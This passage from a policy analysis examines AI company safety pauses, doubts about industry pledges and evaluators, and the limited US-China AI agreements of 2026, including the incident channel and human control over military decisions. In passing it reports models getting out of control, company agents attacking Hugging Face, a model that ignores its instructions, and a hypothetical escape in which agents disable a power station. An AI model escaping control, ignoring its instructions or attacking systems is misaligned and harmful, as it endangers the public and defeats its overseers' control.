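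A recent incident is the most consistent predictor of a company stopping work. Both companies stopped the kind of training or testing that had gone wrong after their own models got out of control. Years of warnings from researchers hadn't led to anything comparable. This is some evidence against the prediction in the paper on the suicide region that warning shots won't slow the race. But the stoppages were brief, and the paper was about whether the race would end.

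Most of the cases also fit a commercial explanation, in which companies accept limits that cost them little. The companies accepted inspections and short pauses, while Anthropic dropped the one pledge that could have delayed it by years. OpenAI's shelved model is the main exception, although selling a product that ignores its instructions might also have lost the company customers and exposed it to lawsuits.

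Companies don't seem to need a safe lead to pause briefly. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, and each stopped some work while the other was close behind. Alberto suggests that Amodei's proposal was easier to make because China was far enough behind for American companies to slow down and stay ahead. If so, a lead may matter more for long limits than for short ones, as the models imply. A delay under Anthropic's current rule would test this directly, but the company hasn't announced one.

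Staff pressure and the prospect of regulation are harder to separate from the other possible causes. Amodei's essay came two months after the Hugging Face attack, after one of his researchers had resigned and while his company was calling for new laws. Any of these might explain it. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit can't have prompted the assessors' contracts, because OpenAI had been negotiating them since at least October, but it might still affect how much access the assessors get next.

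Most of these cases come from two companies in a single year, and one incident influenced several of them. They support the modest prediction that a leading company will pause briefly and alone when its own systems frighten it, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would accept a limit lasting years.

### Are the pledges cheap, or do they protect the leaders?

Sceptics see self-interest in the call to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, because only rich and established ones could afford to comply. Limits might also hold back the open models that Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to fear as competitors. Like members of a cartel, the leading companies would profit if they all slowed down by the same amount, because each would keep its place while spending less.

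The timing of the warnings adds to the suspicion, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

The magazine also questions the evaluators. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years, and that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The payments to Accenture look like the more serious problem, because an evaluator has a reason to go easy on a client that pays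 it an average of $200 million a year.

The law Anthropic drafted in June is meant to address some of this. It would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would use ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing the most lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its obligations would fall on developers of models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, which should spare most newcomers. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computation over time, so the rules could eventually reach much smaller companies and open models.

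A company that speeds up while asking for a joint limit may be insincere, but it may also be racing only because it expects its rivals to race, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. METR's finding about Anthropic fits both explanations, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. Almost any statement by an executive also fits both, because an insincere company could publish the same essay just as easily.

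Admitting evaluators is harder to fake, because a company that breaks its promises has much more to lose from scrutiny than one that keeps them. While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic let METR report an awkward finding, which a company interested only in appearances would probably have avoided. But admitting evaluators is a weaker signal when their access is limited. An assessor who can't read internal messages, and who must involve the company before having a serious conversation with most of its staff, could miss the evidence that would show whether the company is honest.

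## What limits have Washington and Beijing accepted?

Washington and Beijing have accepted less than the leading companies, which have stopped some of their own work for a few weeks. By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments stops either country from training or releasing any model it likes.

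### What did the two presidents agree to in September?

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours. They discussed how the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

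Each government then published its own account of the summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet's statements on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints much of the rest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list of eight points.

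| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The two leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
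| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for talks that include Russia | Not mentioned |

Both texts include the dialogue and the channel, so there is little doubt that both governments accepted them. It is less clear that China accepted Trump's term "super intelligence". Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but continued to use "artificial intelligence".

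The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it gives reason for caution about any agreement that only one side reports. After the May summit, the White House said that the presidents had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements didn't affirm this. After the September talks, Foreign Minister Wang Yi similarly announced that the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in China's summary of the talks, Xi said the two countries "can" do this, and China's own eight points don't include the promise.

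### What did the Shenzhen meeting add?

Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

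The main news from Shenzhen came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a person involved. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while a rule about launching major operations would allow the drone to choose, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

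Neither government has had to settle which version it meant, because no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, as VOA reports. Xi may well have said something of the kind. In 2024 the two countries had agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary of the September talks said that AI must stay under human control. But the leaders were willing to put other things in writing. On the day they met, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). (Russia would have had to agree to any line about AI in that document.)

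Even a written rule would be hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Both armed forces also want to move faster. Liao says China's military has sought to use AI to act before its adversaries can. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

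It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate event. A News, Frudd and The Straits Times describe what the presidents discussed in Shenzhen, but none mentions a formal session of the dialogue.

### What is missing?

The agreements don't cap training compute or require a model to pass any test before release. They don't provide for inspecting data centres or counting chips, and they set no penalty for a government that violates them. If an American or Chinese company trained a model a hundred times larger than any today and released it immediately, neither country would have violated the agreements.

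The United States restricts Chinese AI through export controls, but China has never accepted them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few.

Even the incident channel needs a good deal of work before anyone can use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other,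 and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and disabled a Chinese power station. Beijing might take this for sabotage and retaliate, unless Washington quickly explained what had happened and helped stop the agents.

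But Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its AI, and Beijing might learn from the details what the model could do. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could give the same one. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The channel would be little use against breakout from a future treaty, because a government that was cheating would be unlikely to report itself.

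### Do confidence-building measures lead to arms control?

An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing, so that neither starts a war by mistake. Arms control restricts weapons, normally with verification and enforcement. A state can accept confidence-building measures while competing as hard as before, because they don't change who is ahead.

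The United States and China share a strong interest in avoiding accidents. War on the Rocks reports that a false, AI-generated piece of intelligence nearly started a war between them this spring, during the American campaign against Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

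Its leading precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American presidents used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline led to more and better communication over those fifty years, but this history doesn't show that it led to limits on weapons.

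The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of agreeing to the hotline. The Cuban crisis had frightened them into both, so the hotline may not have caused the test ban. In 1971, arms control talks led to better communication rather than the reverse, when negotiators already working on SALT I also produced an improved hotline and an agreement that each side would notify the other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. That agreement is the closest Cold War parallel to the AI channel.

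Europe offers a better example of modest measures growing into strict ones. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 countries promised to announce large military exercises in advance, but they did not agree to inspections. At Stockholm in 1986, they agreed to let one another inspect exercises on site, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following summer. That December, the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and a 1990 agreement limited the tanks and artillery of European armies. Inspections that went well probably made the later ones easier to accept. But Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending, which may explain most of the progress after that. The process also took 15 years, and the American lead in AI is probably much shorter.

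Washington and Beijing have had less success with each other. Their defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September the two governments said their militaries would agree on a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests they know the existing arrangements are inadequate.

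### What do the two governments say about slowing down?

In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*, Trump wrote on the morning of the September talks that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that two days later he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", put the American lead at one to two years, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

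Good verification could satisfy JD Vance, who doubted a pause because China might not join it. But it would strengthen Trump's objection, because inspectors would need access to American data centres and Trump doesn't want to give it while America is ahead. Bessent seems more comfortable with openness. He said before the summit that "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, though he was talking about incidents rather than inspections.

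Trump sounded a little more flexible after Shenzhen. According to Frudd, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he wouldn't accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". By that standard, he would reject the MIRI draft's cap on training. He might accept a requirement to test models for a few dangerous abilities, which would cost the companies much less.

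In the CNBC interview in which he announced the agreement on military decisions, Bessent also said that the United States "must stay ahead". He said that any AI attack comes from Chinese models and that American frontier laboratories are the best defence. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. He may have meant only deliberate attacks by foreigners, but an official who thinks of AI attacks as Chinese will tend to see the next one as a reason to race.

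Xi's public language is gentler. At the White House he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control". He wanted their competition to be "a race of catching up with one another" instead of a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. In a speech that Fudan University published, the speaker quoted Xi's demand for human control, then compared development and security to the two wings of a bird.

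None of this is an offer to slow down. A government can claim to have AI under control while training ever larger models, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Tribune's article, an Indian opinion piece, concludes that Beijing has taken the high ground in its rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". That may be too harsh, since Washington hasn't publicly offered Beijing an equal cap.

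The two countries suspect each other's motives in similar ways. American hawks such as Dodge and Hochberg say China likes AI arms control because it is behind. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration was interested in AI talks because it feared that the upper hand was passing to China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If each side reads an invitation to talk as a sign of weakness, both have a reason to wait for better terms.

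### What did other countries ask for?

A few days before the Washington summit, 22 political leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations. They came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and from the European Union. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The leaders cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that existing checks had failed.

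This proposal goes well beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to, because it includes both verification and conditions on companies, but it does not include a cap. As The Tribune describes it, the UN body would bring governments together when AI crossed a threshold, but nobody would have to stop training.

The call also gives little sign that countries in the chip supply chain would guarantee a deal between the two powers. South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI chips, and Japan, which supplies important materials and machines, didn't sign. Neither did Britain or India. India has long argued that rules on AI mustn't freeze the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't, and China could raise the same objection to a limit that left America ahead.

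### Is this the most that the rivalry allows?

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult.

This partly matches Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead refuses a deal, as does a follower that is very close behind. Trump talks as if the United States is far ahead. If Chinese officials think China is very close behind, neither government has much reason to bargain, although at most one of them can be right about the gap.

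War on the Rocks also predicts little progress on limits, because the great powers show no interest in new arms treaties. Nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring, so governments are reluctant to give any of it up.

Other specialists see the dialogue as a possible beginning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system. Shared incidents could then give them something specific to work on.

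The timing partly supports this view. In May, Xinhua mentioned only a dialogue. The channel for incidents came in September, after the Hugging Face attack. Triolo's example of an incident that would trigger a notification is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. The presidents had agreed to the dialogue before the attack, but the attack may well have helped produce the channel.

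November's results fit McGuire's view better. The presidents reached an unwritten understanding about military decisions that requires little of either of them, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same week. Two months is a short test, though, and the Cold War examples suggest that a serious scare can suddenly change what governments will accept.

The effect of a scare would depend heavily on what kind it was. After the Cuban crisis, both leaders could see that they had nearly destroyed each other. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many Americans would blame China instead of AI, and many Chinese would blame the United States if an American model caused the damage in China. An incident would be more likely to extend the agreements if systems from both countries had gone wrong, or if the government responsible had warned the other in time to limit the harm. A government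 that gave such a warning would be revealing a weakness to its rival because it expected that doing so would make it safer.
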